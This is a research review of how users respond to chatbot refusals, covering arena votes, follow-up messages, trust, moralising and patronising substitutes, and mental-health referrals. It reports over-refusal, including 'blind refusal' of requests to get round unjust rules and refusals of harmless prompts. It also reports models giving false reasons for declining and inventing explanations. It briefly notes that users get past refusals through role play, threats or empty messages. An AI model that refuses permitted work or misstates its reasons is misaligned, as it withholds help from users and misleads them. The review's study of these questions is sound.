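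Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because users feel judged. That may be part of the reason, but a refusal can be labelled ethical without mentioning ethics. Pasch's example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The replies that compete with each kind of refusal probably differ too. In the example of a technical refusal, a model without live data declines to give the current price of gold. A rival model that names a price may well have made it up, but one that answers a question refused on ethical grounds may give the user exactly what they wanted.

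The penalty was smaller for sensitive prompts. When OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, ethical refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for other prompts. For prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% and lost 34%. Pasch takes this as a sign that users accept refusals more readily when the reason is obvious. But these are raw percentages, and when one model refuses a prompt as illegal, the other will often refuse it too. Two refusals would tend to produce a tie, and just over half of the votes on illegal activity were ties.

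About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, including light jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of the penalty is therefore probably for over-refusal.

Longer ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning, which is large given the average of 8%. Refusals whose content was closer to the prompt also won more often, but only by 1.6 points. Pasch recommends adding context, reasons or alternatives, but the study didn't record which of these the longer refusals contained, and people who compare replies tend to favour longer ones anyway.

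Like any choice between replies, these votes measure relative preference, not satisfaction. The user who wants a lie for the boss would vote for a good lie over a discreet message, but might have been content with the message if it were the only reply. A 4% win rate shows that people who can see an answer almost always choose it over a refusal. It doesn't show whether the refusal mildly disappointed or infuriated them, or which of two refusals they would have preferred.

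Arena votes are more informative about competition between models, because someone with two chatbots open is in much the same position as an Arena voter. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental-health support, one participant responded to refusals from ChatGPT by switching to Gemini.

### Refusals among right and wrong answers

The alternative to a refusal may also be a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed each of 599 American participants 18 general-knowledge questions with prewritten replies, which were either correct, false but plausible, or refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of every reply that gave an answer.

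The researchers divided participants into five groups:

| Group | Refusals | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rare refusals, without or with a reason (two groups) | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Frequent refusals, without or with a reason (two groups) | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The unexplained refusal was simply "I'm unable to answer that question." In the other version, the model added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

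Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals. The gap between wrong answers and refusals was roughly 1.5 points, about twice the gap between correct and wrong answers. Participants also rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones.

Participants may not have realized that the answers they preferred were false. The published averages imply that they rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 and wrong ones at about 3.1, which is slightly above the middle of the scale. They had doubts about the wrong answers but on average thought them fairly accurate. They also had no use for the information, so believing a wrong answer did them no harm. Someone who acts on a false answer about medicine or the law may later wish the model had refused.

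Nahar and colleagues warn that if people reward a dubious answer more than an honest "I don't know", a model trained on their preferences may learn to guess.

#### How often the model refuses

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Satisfaction with frequent refusals rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Without a reason, satisfaction was so low that the frequency of refusals made no difference. The second pair of refusals apparently removed most of the benefit of giving a reason.

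There are at least two possible explanations. Participants may forgive a model for lacking information once or twice, but start to think it incompetent by the fourth time. Or they may have tired of the wording, since the frequent group saw each of the two stock reasons twice and the rare group saw each only once. A version of the study with four different, specific reasons would help decide between these explanations.

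Even the explained refusals received a rating below 2 out of 5. Across all 18 replies, participants who received two explained refusals gave an average rating of 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 from those who received none.

The "rare" rate in this experiment was one refusal in nine, which is more than most people get in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in about 2.5% of sampled replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, two large public collections of chatbot conversations. A later analysis of the same sources, described below, found rates between 2% and 6% for three OpenAI models in ordinary WildChat conversations, but 22% for Llama 2 13B, one of Meta's older and stricter models. The results for frequent refusals probably apply best to people whose work often involves requests a model might refuse, such as security researchers or crime novelists.

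The experiment gives good evidence that people like getting an answer and that explanations lose their appeal over time. But its refusals all concerned missing knowledge and none came with a substitute, so it can't show how people would react to a model that could do the task but refuses on principle, or whether a substitute would keep its appeal longer than an explanation. There is some reason to expect that a substitute would, since a good one is different each time and helps with the task at hand, but a model that kept proposing the same kind of alternative might become just as tiresome.

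### What users do next

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. In one pair of conversations, two users sent Vicuna-13B identical requests for a violent speech by a gangster. The user who was refused left, while the one who received an answer wrote again.

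Kireyev compared thousands of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to see whether users sent another message after the model's first reply. The comparison adjusted for the content of the prompt and how risky a moderation tool judged it. Without this adjustment, refusals can look far worse than they are, because people who make risky requests are often less likely to continue whatever the model replies. For a model called Koala-13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts.

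Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. For GPT-4o, the drop was about 8 points in ordinary traffic and 3 in a sample chosen for risky prompts, so the effect depends on who is asking as well as on the model.

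Users often leave even after a full answer. When one version of GPT-4 Turbo answered, about 36% to 41% of conversations continued. Short refusals from that model lowered the rate by about 17 percentage points, and long ones by about 10. This fits Pasch's finding about length, although neither study shows what the extra words contained.

#### Staying is not the same as being satisfied

Kireyev also had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent right after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request. Another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tactics such as role play, manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% of messages after an answer. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

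Chatbot users often reword their requests, so not all of this is a reaction to being refused. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), about 43% of follow-up messages in WildChat were new attempts at an earlier request, and fewer than 2% were positive feedback. The two studies classified messages differently, but together they suggest that users retry much more after a refusal. They also show that a lack of thanks is weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

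In general, a longer conversation may be a bad sign. Users in *MonitrLLM* (2026) said that 30% of their language-model conversations with a follow-up message had failed, compared with 12% of those without one. An operator who measured only whether users kept typing would count a refusal that started a long argument as a success.

Data from GPT-3.5 Turbo show how misleading the measure can be. In the model's risky sample, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. But 41% of the messages they sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often produced the content it had just refused. Users who sent one therefore had little reason to reword their request or consider an alternative.

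#### Arguing with the reason

Other users dispute the model's reason for declining. For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 chats, mostly from people without technical expertise. In one, a user asks for restaurants within a mile, and the model replies that it has no real-time data or location-specific information. The user asks what it means by real-time data, then why it can't send historical data instead, and finally what it knows most about. The chat ends after another general reply.

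The user's argument is sensible. A list of restaurants doesn't have to be completely current, so the user has found a weakness in the stated reason and proposed a substitute that the reason wouldn't rule out. In the last question, the user is also looking for something the model can do. People revise their requests in much the same way when they expect a refusal, but this user had to do it after the refusal, one message at a time.

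Some users find the substitute themselves. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with the chatbot over more than a year. One student asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about their qualifications to be a community assistant in a residential building. It declined because it had no personal qualifications or experiences. The student then asked "how can i answer" the question, got a usable outline, and asked for a sample answer, which ChatGPT wrote.

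ChatGPT could have offered that outline in its first reply. The student lost only a couple of turns, but had to work out that rewording the request slightly would make it acceptable. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book, learned that it couldn't see images, replied "dumbass" and left.

#### Whether users accept the substitute

None of these studies measures how often users accept a substitute. Kireyev's categories cover retrying, getting around the refusal, changing the subject, complaining, thanking and "other", so there is no separate category for a user who writes "yes, do that instead". Users who leave satisfied with the substitute they received count as driven away.

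One of Kireyev's results suggests that users may react differently to different kinds of refusal. In ordinary traffic, refusals by GPT-4o mini made no clear difference to whether users continued. A second automatic judge classified 82% of those refusals as compliance, and Kireyev suspects that many were "soft" refusals, which can decline one thing and provide another. Perhaps users carried on because they had received something useful. But the second judge may have been right, and many of these replies may not have been refusals. Researchers could use the same logs to find out, by marking whether each refusal offered a substitute, delivered one or did neither.

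There is a little more evidence on what models do when a user declines a substitute. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) found that only 2% of the replies that kept urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

### Coming back another day

Votes and next messages don't show whether refusals drive users away permanently, because a user who leaves one conversation may return an hour later. Kireyev mentions an earlier study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange, and 90% followed three or fewer. These failures include misunderstandings as well as refusals, and some of those customers might have stopped using the chatbot anyway.

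Ammari and colleagues followed the same students from week to week. Replies in which ChatGPT stated a limitation, such as having no internet access or personal experience, made up about 7% of the turns they labelled. Students who received more of these replies tended to use ChatGPT less the following week. This association was at least as strong as the one for wrong or inconsistent answers. Apologies were the strongest predictor of more use.

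Ammari and colleagues explain this by *repair gratification*, their term for the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right. A student who points out a wrong answer can get an apology and a correction. When ChatGPT declines at the start, there is no mistake to admit, so the student has to find a way around the limitation alone. If this explanation is right, delivering a substitute might give some of the same satisfaction, because the model takes over part of the effort.

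The explanation is plausible, but the statistics don't establish it. ChatGPT mostly apologised to students who had stayed to argue about a mistake, and those students may have been keener users already. A second analysis looked at how long students kept using ChatGPT at all. It linked ChatGPT's statements about its limitations to a much lower risk of stopping. The risk was similarly low for wrong answers, code writing and job applications. Good and bad experiences were both linked to continued use, most likely because heavy users have more of both.

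The apologies in this finding were for errors, so it doesn't mean that models should go back to apologising when they refuse. The apologies also helped most when they came with a correction. One student received an apology on every turn while ChatGPT repeatedly failed to fix some code.

### Competence, honesty and good will

People can trust a model's *competence* (it knows what it is talking about), its *honesty* (what it tells them is true, including its reasons for declining), and its *good will* (it acts in their interest, or at least not against it). A refusal could affect each differently. A model that says "I don't know enough about your job to write something believable" admits a lack of competence, but a user might find it honest.

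#### Competence

Only competence has been measured at all directly. Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated the answers of refusing and non-refusing systems as equally accurate, and thought the systems equally confident in them. The researchers had expected people to put more faith in the answers of a model that sometimes declined, because it might seem more careful.

In this experiment, though, half of the answers were wrong in every group, whether or not the system refused. The refusing systems weren't more careful, so participants would have been mistaken to trust them more. A fairer test would give one group a model that declines the questions it would have got wrong, and let participants check some of its answers. If they still didn't trust it more, that would be much stronger evidence that users don't take refusals as a sign of care.

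Refusals didn't lower participants' overall opinion of the system much either. At the end, participants rated the system on 13 items, including whether it was friendly, competent, trustworthy, reliable and useful. The average rating didn't differ significantly between the five groups, even though participants had strongly disliked the individual refusals. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher on the five-point scale.

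The overall score is a poor measure of trust. The researchers merged the 13 items into one number because the answers were so closely related. As a result, someone who thought the system more honest but less useful after a refusal could get the same score as someone who noticed nothing.

#### Honesty

There is less evidence on honesty. Zheng and colleagues collected transparency ratings, which are close to a measure of honesty, but partial compliance scored highest among the refusals, so people can evidently rate a reply as transparent when it isn't.

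Models sometimes give incorrect reasons for declining. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming chats selected because the user might have misunderstood what the model could do. The model refused at least once in 138 of them, and its justifications weren't always correct. A user who is told a task is impossible, and then gets the same model to do it by rewording the request, has reason to doubt the next refusal.

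Users' reactions to a false explanation are easier to see in conversations about errors. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) identifies 24 WildChat conversations in which users pursued a mistake over several turns, and analyses six closely. The users corrected the model, tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, asked why it had gone wrong, and complained.

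The thesis takes its title from one of the complaints. A user asks for a link to a laptop's driver page, gets one broken link after another, and writes, "I have to find it myself." The model apologises and suggests that the link may have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked. Erdal argues that a model has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply, so when a user demands an explanation, it writes something that sounds like one.

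Erdal classes this as a complaint about unmet expectations. In another chat, the user suspects the model of deceiving them, which Erdal classes as a complaint about moral misconduct. The first user has lost trust in the model's competence and the second in its honesty. Refusals probably divide people in the same way. A user who believes "I can't" may think the model limited, while one who suspects it could do the task but won't may think it dishonest. Erdal chose the six conversations for errors rather than refusals, and six are too few to show how common either reaction is.

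#### Good will

Whether a principled refusal can raise trust is mainly a question of good will and honesty. According to Pasch, users may see an ethical refusal as a judgement by a machine that has no right to judge them, or as a sign that the model has standards and won't be used to harm people, including the users themselves.

Pasch concludes from the votes that the first effect is stronger, but the votes only show which reply people preferred. A voter can pick the model that wrote the lie for the boss and still trust the other one more. The work by Nahar and colleagues doesn't show which effect is stronger either, because a model that reports conflicting information isn't acting on principle.

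Existing trust may also affect how people receive a refusal, as Magnan and colleagues suggested for patients whose usual doctor denied a request. If the same is true of chatbots, someone who has used a model happily for a year might accept a refusal that would put off a newcomer. Any difference between the reactions of long-standing users and newcomers would then reflect their history with the model more than its wording.

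A direct test would measure what people believe after the refusal instead of how much they liked it. One group could ask for the lie and receive it, and another could receive a refusal with a reason and a discreet message to send instead. The model could then tell both groups something they couldn't easily check, and the researchers could see who relied on it. People might reason that a model that won't deceive their boss is less likely to deceive them. They might also decide it is on the boss's side and be less willing to tell it anything private.

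## When a substitute sounds moralising

A model can offer the same help in two ways, one of which also tells the user that they were wrong to ask for something else. Suppose a model won't write the lie for the boss but is willing to write a short note that apologises for the missed day and leaves out the reason. It could introduce the note with either of these replies, both invented for illustration:

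| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "I won't make up an excuse, but I can write your boss a short note that apologises and doesn't give a reason." |
| Normative suggestion | "Rather than deceiving your boss, it would be better to send a short note that apologises and doesn't give a reason. I can write that for you." |

Both replies leave the user with the same note. The second is a *normative suggestion*, one of the features that Li and colleagues coded. To count as one under their rule, a reply must imply that the user's original plan is the wrong thing to do, propose a different action, and present that action as better or more appropriate. The neutral reply proposes a different action but doesn't rank it above the lie.

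A model can recommend one option over another without moralising. If a user asks for help lying to their boss, the model can appeal to the user's own interests: "A note without a reason is safer, because your boss can't catch you out in it." A user who knows the boss better can disagree without having to defend their own character.

Sometimes the moral advice is the whole substitute. In one of Li and colleagues' coded examples, a user asks for a toxic remark that a white person might make while bragging. Gemini Pro, an older Google model, never states a refusal. It calls the request a very good question, then explains that it's best to avoid bragging and let your actions speak for themselves.

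Based on the results for each model, about 36% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' study contained a normative suggestion. Across the two companies followed over time, the rate rose from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 50% for GPT-5.3, but fell from 54% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are rough because the judge model often disagreed with the human coders about which refusals contained such a suggestion.

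### Advice about what is "important"

*‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) examines how chatbots regulate moral values when they refuse "unsafe" requests. It analyses a corpus of refusals using systemic functional linguistics, which studies language by what it does for its speakers. The analysis covers three kinds of resource for managing the relationship between speakers (*positioning*, *tuning* and *orienting*) and *appraisal*, the language people use to evaluate things.

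Zappavigna found that the refusals start apologetically and then tend to make the matter sound more serious. They repeatedly invoke propriety, or right and wrong conduct, and condense values into fixed attitudes as the chatbot advises the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

In the missed-work case, if the model added "It's important to be honest with your employer", it would turn a question about one awkward message into a question about whether the user values honesty. The user wouldn't want to argue against honesty, so they couldn't easily reply that this particular lie would do no harm.

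Some models now rarely cite broad principles when they refuse. Li and colleagues, who code these as *statements of principle*, found them in 1% of refusals from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Qwen3-32B. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly criticise the specific request instead. Apologising and moralising don't always go together, since GPT-4o nearly always apologised but hardly ever called a request wrong.

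### Why people avoid giving moral reasons

The refusals people wrote in Mitkova's study were mostly about ordinary favours, so it left open whether people would be as tactful when refusing to do something wrong. Bisel and Kramer (2014) tested this more directly in *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, asking 234 working adults to respond to an unethical request from a supervisor, a coworker or a subordinate. Although the participants privately thought the request unethical, they avoided openly moral reasons and tended to cite company policy.

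Models give ethical reasons far more often than policy ones, roughly the reverse of what workers do. This may be partly because workers, unlike models, have to face the same supervisor the next morning. Citing policy can be cowardly, but it also lets the other person withdraw the request without admitting to anything, and the work doesn't get done whichever reason is given.

People may also doubt that an AI is entitled to judge them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people were reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. They doubted that it could understand the details of a situation, and they wanted to be able to question a moral judgement and hold somebody responsible for it. The paper distinguishes making moral decisions from complying with moral rules. A refusal worded as "my guidelines don't allow it" presents the model as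 following a rule, while "that would be wrong" presents it as the judge. If the distinction matters to users, they should mind the first wording less, provided the guidelines do forbid the request.

No experiment has tested the effect of moral wording by changing only that wording and keeping the substitute the same. The penalty Pasch found for ethical refusals also reflects the fact that users didn't get an answer.

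### Requests about suicide and self-harm

Moralising is hardest to justify when the user may be in danger. In Li and colleagues' study, 15 of the 200 requests concerned suicide or self-harm. The models refused about nine in ten of these requests. Those refusals were the gentlest in the study, but about 40% of them still presented the request as wrong.

Two of the coded examples show that a model can decline and offer a substitute without criticising the request. A user asks Llama 2 what to take so as never to wake up. The model declines because it is "not safe or ethical" to encourage or assist self-harm, then mentions crisis hotlines. Another user asks an early Mistral model how to end their life. It replies, "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling", says there is hope, and suggests contacting a friend, a relative or a helpline. Both models withhold the information and offer similar substitutes,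 but Li and colleagues count only the first reply as presenting the request as wrong.

Read literally, the condemnation in Llama 2's response applies to anyone who would help with self-harm, not to the user. Some of the 40% may be similar cases. But a person in that state could easily take "not ethical" as a judgment of themselves.

Li and colleagues point out that such users may already feel a great deal of shame and self-blame, citing two reviews of research on shame and self-harm. They also cite the 2022 guideline on self-harm from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which emphasises non-judgemental attitudes. Criticism could deepen the distress that the refusal is supposed to help with. It also seems likely to make the substitute less useful, since a person who feels condemned has less reason to try the suggested helpline.

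The study used only 15 requests and didn't test how anyone reacted. Still, a user who is considering suicide has probably already heard arguments that it is wrong, so the criticism adds little.

### When the judgement is mistaken

A normative suggestion also depends on the model being right about what the user should do. Suppose the employee missed work to look after a sick child, and the company has just made such absences grounds for dismissal, including those from before the rule existed. A model that replies "It would be better to be honest with your boss" is then siding with the company, even though the company behaved worse than the employee.

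Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how models respond when a user wants help getting round a bad rule. They use *blind refusal* for a model's tendency to decline such requests regardless of whether the rule is defensible. Drawing on political philosophy, they set out four kinds of reason why a rule might not deserve obedience:

- The body that made the rule has no right to make it, for example because it seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction.
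- The rule itself is bad, because it is arbitrary, obsolete or unfair in the burdens it imposes.
- The rule is sound, but someone applies it unfairly, for instance retroactively or only to some people.
- The rule is sound and fairly applied, but the user has a compelling reason to break it.

A fifth set of cases, with just and properly applied rules, served as a control. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, which involved 19 types of authority, from national governments to landlords and housing associations. Automated checks rejected any case where a reasonable person wouldn't immediately see the injustice, leaving 1,290. The researchers sent these to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its classifications and agreed closely about whether the model had helped.

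Models gave usable help with 24.6% of requests to get round a bad rule, compared with 4.2% of requests to get round a just one. The need for dangerous information doesn't fully explain why they helped so rarely with bad rules, because they also didn't help in 59.6% of the cases that needed no such information.

The models differed widely. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests to break bad rules, but also with a third of the requests to break good ones, so it was mainly more permissive. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 8% and 11% of the requests to break bad rules. Pattison and colleagues thought that Gemini and Claude engaged best with whether a rule was legitimate, but no model both helped often with breaking bad rules and rarely with breaking good ones.

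#### What counts as a refusal here

The 75.4% of replies that didn't help include *deflections*, in which the model gives sympathy, general information or an alternative that doesn't let the user do what they asked. A model that referred a tenant to a legal channel would therefore count as having refused. The researchers deliberately wrote requests from users who wanted to break the rule rather than challenge it, so almost any lawful substitute would also count as a refusal.

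Some of those substitutes could be good. A tenant facing a discriminatory housing policy might do better with a formal complaint than with a trick for avoiding the policy. But one scenario involves a journalist under authoritarian censorship, and advising them to go through the proper channels would be useless. It would also sound moralising, however politely the model put it, because it assumes that the censor's rule deserves respect, which the journalist denies.

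Pattison and colleagues didn't measure tone, so a blind refusal may contain no criticism of the user. In 56.5% of the replies that didn't help, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, though that figure is probably too high because the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too readily labelled replies as containing such discussion. If a model concludes that a rule is unfair but still declines, it can't honestly tell the user that breaking the rule would be wrong, so it would have to give another reason, such as the risk to the user or its own guidelines.

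The models' caution is defensible because they see only the user's side. The researchers designed these cases so that the user was right to call the rule unjust, but real users who make that complaint aren't always right. GPT-5.4 also flagged a harm separate from the rule itself, such as legal exposure or physical danger, in about 70% of the replies that didn't help, although Pattison and colleagues think this is too many. These reasons support declining but not moralising, because a model that sees only one side doesn't have enough information to criticise the user.

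### The case for open disapproval

Some people do ask for things they shouldn't, and tact has drawbacks too. Bisel and Adame (2019), in *Encouraging upward ethical dissent in organizations*, start from the concern that if employees can't publicly call something unethical, their colleagues can't consider that judgement together or change how they work. A worker who blames company policy when refusing a request leaves open whether it would be fine under a different policy.

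This argument applies only partly to chatbots, because it depends on colleagues hearing the objection and most conversations with a chatbot are private. But the user still hears it, and a user who hasn't thought about the other person might reconsider.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues suggest in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that a robot that refuses an immoral command too politely may seem to approve of the behaviour, even though it won't take part. Jackson and Williams (2020) write in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that robots can also misrepresent their moral commitments, and weaken people's sense of the norm involved, by automatically asking for clarification when a command is ambiguous. For example, a robot that asks "Which one?" when told to break a window sounds ready to do it.

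In the creative-writing study, by contrast, participants told Qin and colleagues that a question about their motives could make a refusal gentler. The findings are compatible because those writers had asked for nothing wrong and because "Why do you want this?", unlike "Which one?", doesn't imply that the model will go ahead.

Objecting can also change what people do. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which people told a small robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just finished building. When told to knock down that tower, the robot protested, and it showed signs of distress if they insisted. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had run out of refusals. The effect also appeared when the robot communicated by text. However, the robot pleaded for its tower without condemning anyone, so the experiments are stronger evidence for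 the effect of an objection than for that of a moral judgement.

#### Matching the rebuke to the request

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) considered how strong disapproval should be when it is appropriate. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, they proposed that the threat to the person's face should be proportional to the seriousness of the request. They tested this with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play Battleship.

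In the videos, one student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot for something improper. The minor request is for a hint about how to win, and the serious one is to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant watched all four combinations, in varying orders, and rated the robot after each. The researchers analysed the answers of 58 people.

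| Request | Response to the mild question | Response to the rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About the right harshness | Much too harsh, and participants liked the robot less |
| A look in the wallet | Not quite harsh enough, and too polite, but no clear drop in liking | About the right harshness |

The pattern fits the proposal, but Jackson and colleagues found much stronger evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint than that the mild question was too soft for the wallet. The Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, were nearly 89,000 for the first and only 2.7, which is weak, for the second. The researchers conclude that a robot unsure how to respond should err on the side of the milder reply.

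The reply participants heard did not affect how serious they thought each request was or whether they thought the robot could permissibly comply. A mild reply to the wallet request, for example, did not make looking in the wallet seem more acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suspect this is because neither reply suggested that the robot was willing to comply. If so, a clear refusal may be enough to avoid seeming to approve of the request.

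This was a small experiment about a physical robot, and the participants watched somebody else being corrected. People may resent a rebuke that they would find fitting if it were directed at a stranger. Both replies also expressed disapproval and neither included a substitute, so the experiment compares gentle criticism with harsh criticism and can't show whether a refusal without criticism would have done better.

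Briggs and colleagues propose that a robot consider how serious the request is, whether the person knew it was wrong, how certain the robot is of its own interpretation, and whether its social position allows it to blame people. When the robot is uncertain, it may need to soften its reply or find out more. A chatbot is usually uncertain about all of this, since it sees only a few sentences from someone it can't identify.

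They also distinguish a robot that objects to what it would be doing ("I would be a bad robot if I did that!") from one that condemns the person for asking. A model that takes the first approach can be open about its values without judging the user. "I don't want to help mislead your boss, but I can write a short note that doesn't give a reason" expresses disapproval only of the lie. For a lie about one day off, which is closer to the hint than to the wallet, that is probably as much disapproval as the request warrants.

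### What developers intend and what models do

Developers have said they don't want moralising. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats it as something people generally find disrespectful, and OpenAI's 2024 sample refusal of the would-be shoplifter contains no criticism. But tests of whether the models avoid moralising have had mixed results.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against developers' own published rules, some of which concern judgemental refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest overall, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution as it then stood. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgemental refusals.

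A high overall score evidently doesn't mean that a model rarely passes judgement, because an average over many rules can hide a weakness in one of them. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the request wrong in most of its refusals. This is compatible with a high overall score, because the study used requests chosen for being harmful and counted any explicit criticism, deserved or not.

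OpenAI's advantage may not have lasted, because its later models criticise harmful requests far more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also avoided judgement mostly by giving no reason and offering no alternative, which makes its record less impressive. A developer could meet a rule against moralising the same way, by training a model to give these bare refusals, which users rate lowest.

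## When a substitute sounds patronising

A model that declines a request and proposes something else has to guess what the user needs, already knows and can cope with. Suppose a user asks for a lie to tell their boss about a missed day of work, and mentions nothing else. If the model declines and suggests stress counsellors, it has guessed that the user is under strain. If it offers tips on how to begin an email, it has guessed that the user can't write one. It has no grounds for either guess, and both probably underestimate the user. Such a reply can offend even when it sounds kind and makes no moral judgement of the request.

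### Advice nobody asked for

The best-known study of this problem, Heritage and Sefi's *Dilemmas of advice* (1992), examined conversations between first-time mothers and British health visitors, community nurses who call on families with new babies. Advising someone to do something implies that they didn't know to do it or weren't going to. A new mother has particular reason to mind this, because the health visitor has official authority to judge her care of the child.

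Mothers seldom asked for advice. Ranzani (2024), in *“Doing being a good parent” in the pediatric clinic*, reports that mothers started only 7 of the advice sequences (10%) and health visitors started the rest. Heritage and Sefi attribute this to a fear of seeming ignorant or incompetent. When mothers did ask, they mostly proposed an answer themselves, so the visitor only had to confirm it.

In Shaw's (2012) *Advice giving in telephone interactions between mothers and their young adult daughters*, mothers who had asked for advice were the most likely to treat it as new information, saying "oh" or "right". Others said "mm" or "yeah", which acknowledges advice without accepting it, or said they already knew.

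Health visitors most often gave advice before anyone had established that there was a problem. Heritage and Sefi contrast this with a slower approach:

1. The visitor asks a general question.
2. The mother's answer hints at a problem.
3. The visitor asks about that problem.
4. The mother gives details.
5. The visitor gives advice.

By the last step, the visitor and the mother both recognise the problem, and the visitor can fit the advice to it without assuming the mother is ignorant. A chatbot that offers a substitute in the same message as the refusal skips the middle steps.

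An experiment by Goldsmith, summarised by Shaw, supports the idea that the offence comes partly from the lack of an invitation. Participants read identical advice in different scenarios, and the more it seemed that someone had asked for it, the less threatening they found it. Heritage reports in *Advice giving*, a follow-up to the health visitor study, that much of the advice in these visits may cause tension between mother and nurse.

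In *The other side of the story*, a mother recalls a health visitor who told her to throw away a baby walker and spoke "like we were stupid". She thought it was common sense to keep the walker away from the stairs and the ironing board. Baby walkers do injure children, so the advice may have been sound, but the visitor seemed to assume that the mother hadn't thought about the danger.

Patronising advice can also make it harder to guess what someone needs next time. Some parents interviewed for *Giving offspring a healthy start* found health advice so preachy and standardised that they felt like hiding their concerns. If they do, the nurse will know even less about what they need at the next visit.

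Parents don't always avoid asking for advice. Ranzani filmed 23 check-ups with Italian paediatricians and found that parents had asked for 78 of the 145 pieces of advice given. The country, profession and decade all differ from the British study, so it's hard to say why these parents asked so much more. They still took care to show how much they knew when they asked. *Epistemic Trust as an Interactional Accomplishment in Pediatric Well Child Visits* (Caronia and Ranzani, 2024) shows that parents in the same check-ups sometimes resisted advice they had requested, then accepted it once the paediatrician had dealt with their doubts.

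A chatbot user differs slightly from these parents because the user has asked for something, though not for the substitute. A closer parallel is the child protection helpline that Shaw mentions, where a caller who wants the helpline to involve social services may get advice instead. That caller can resent the advice for what it implies, and also because the helpline didn't do what they wanted.

### Referrals as care and as dismissal

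When people use chatbots for mental-health support, the substitute is often a referral to a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025, of whom 32 used language models for mental-health support and 21 were mental-health professionals. It then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals.

Survey participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 (standard deviation 1.70) and users 3.64 (standard deviation 1.92), so both groups were close to neutral. The gap between them is small compared with the spread of the answers, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The researchers based the descriptions on news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly report bad experiences. Only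 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves while seeking support.

The interviews are more informative because people explained what they thought a reply implied about them. The table gives some of their examples, and its middle column offers an interpretation of the assumption behind each reply.

| What the chatbot suggested | What it assumed | How the user took it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional help, to a man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre | That he could get help | He was angry and sad, but later thought the chatbot was right |
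| Seeing a doctor, to an older man who had remarked that a single drink now tires him | That he wanted medical advice and didn't know where to get it | He felt "infantilized" |
| A walk outside or time in nature, to a woman with a disability | That she could easily go out | She called it ableist and said it could cause more distress |
| 988, the American crisis line, to the same woman | That calling was safe | She feared a police visit and a loss of privacy |
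| A conversation about fiction, to a woman asking about the ritual use of a prayer | That make-believe would do instead | She found it insulting |

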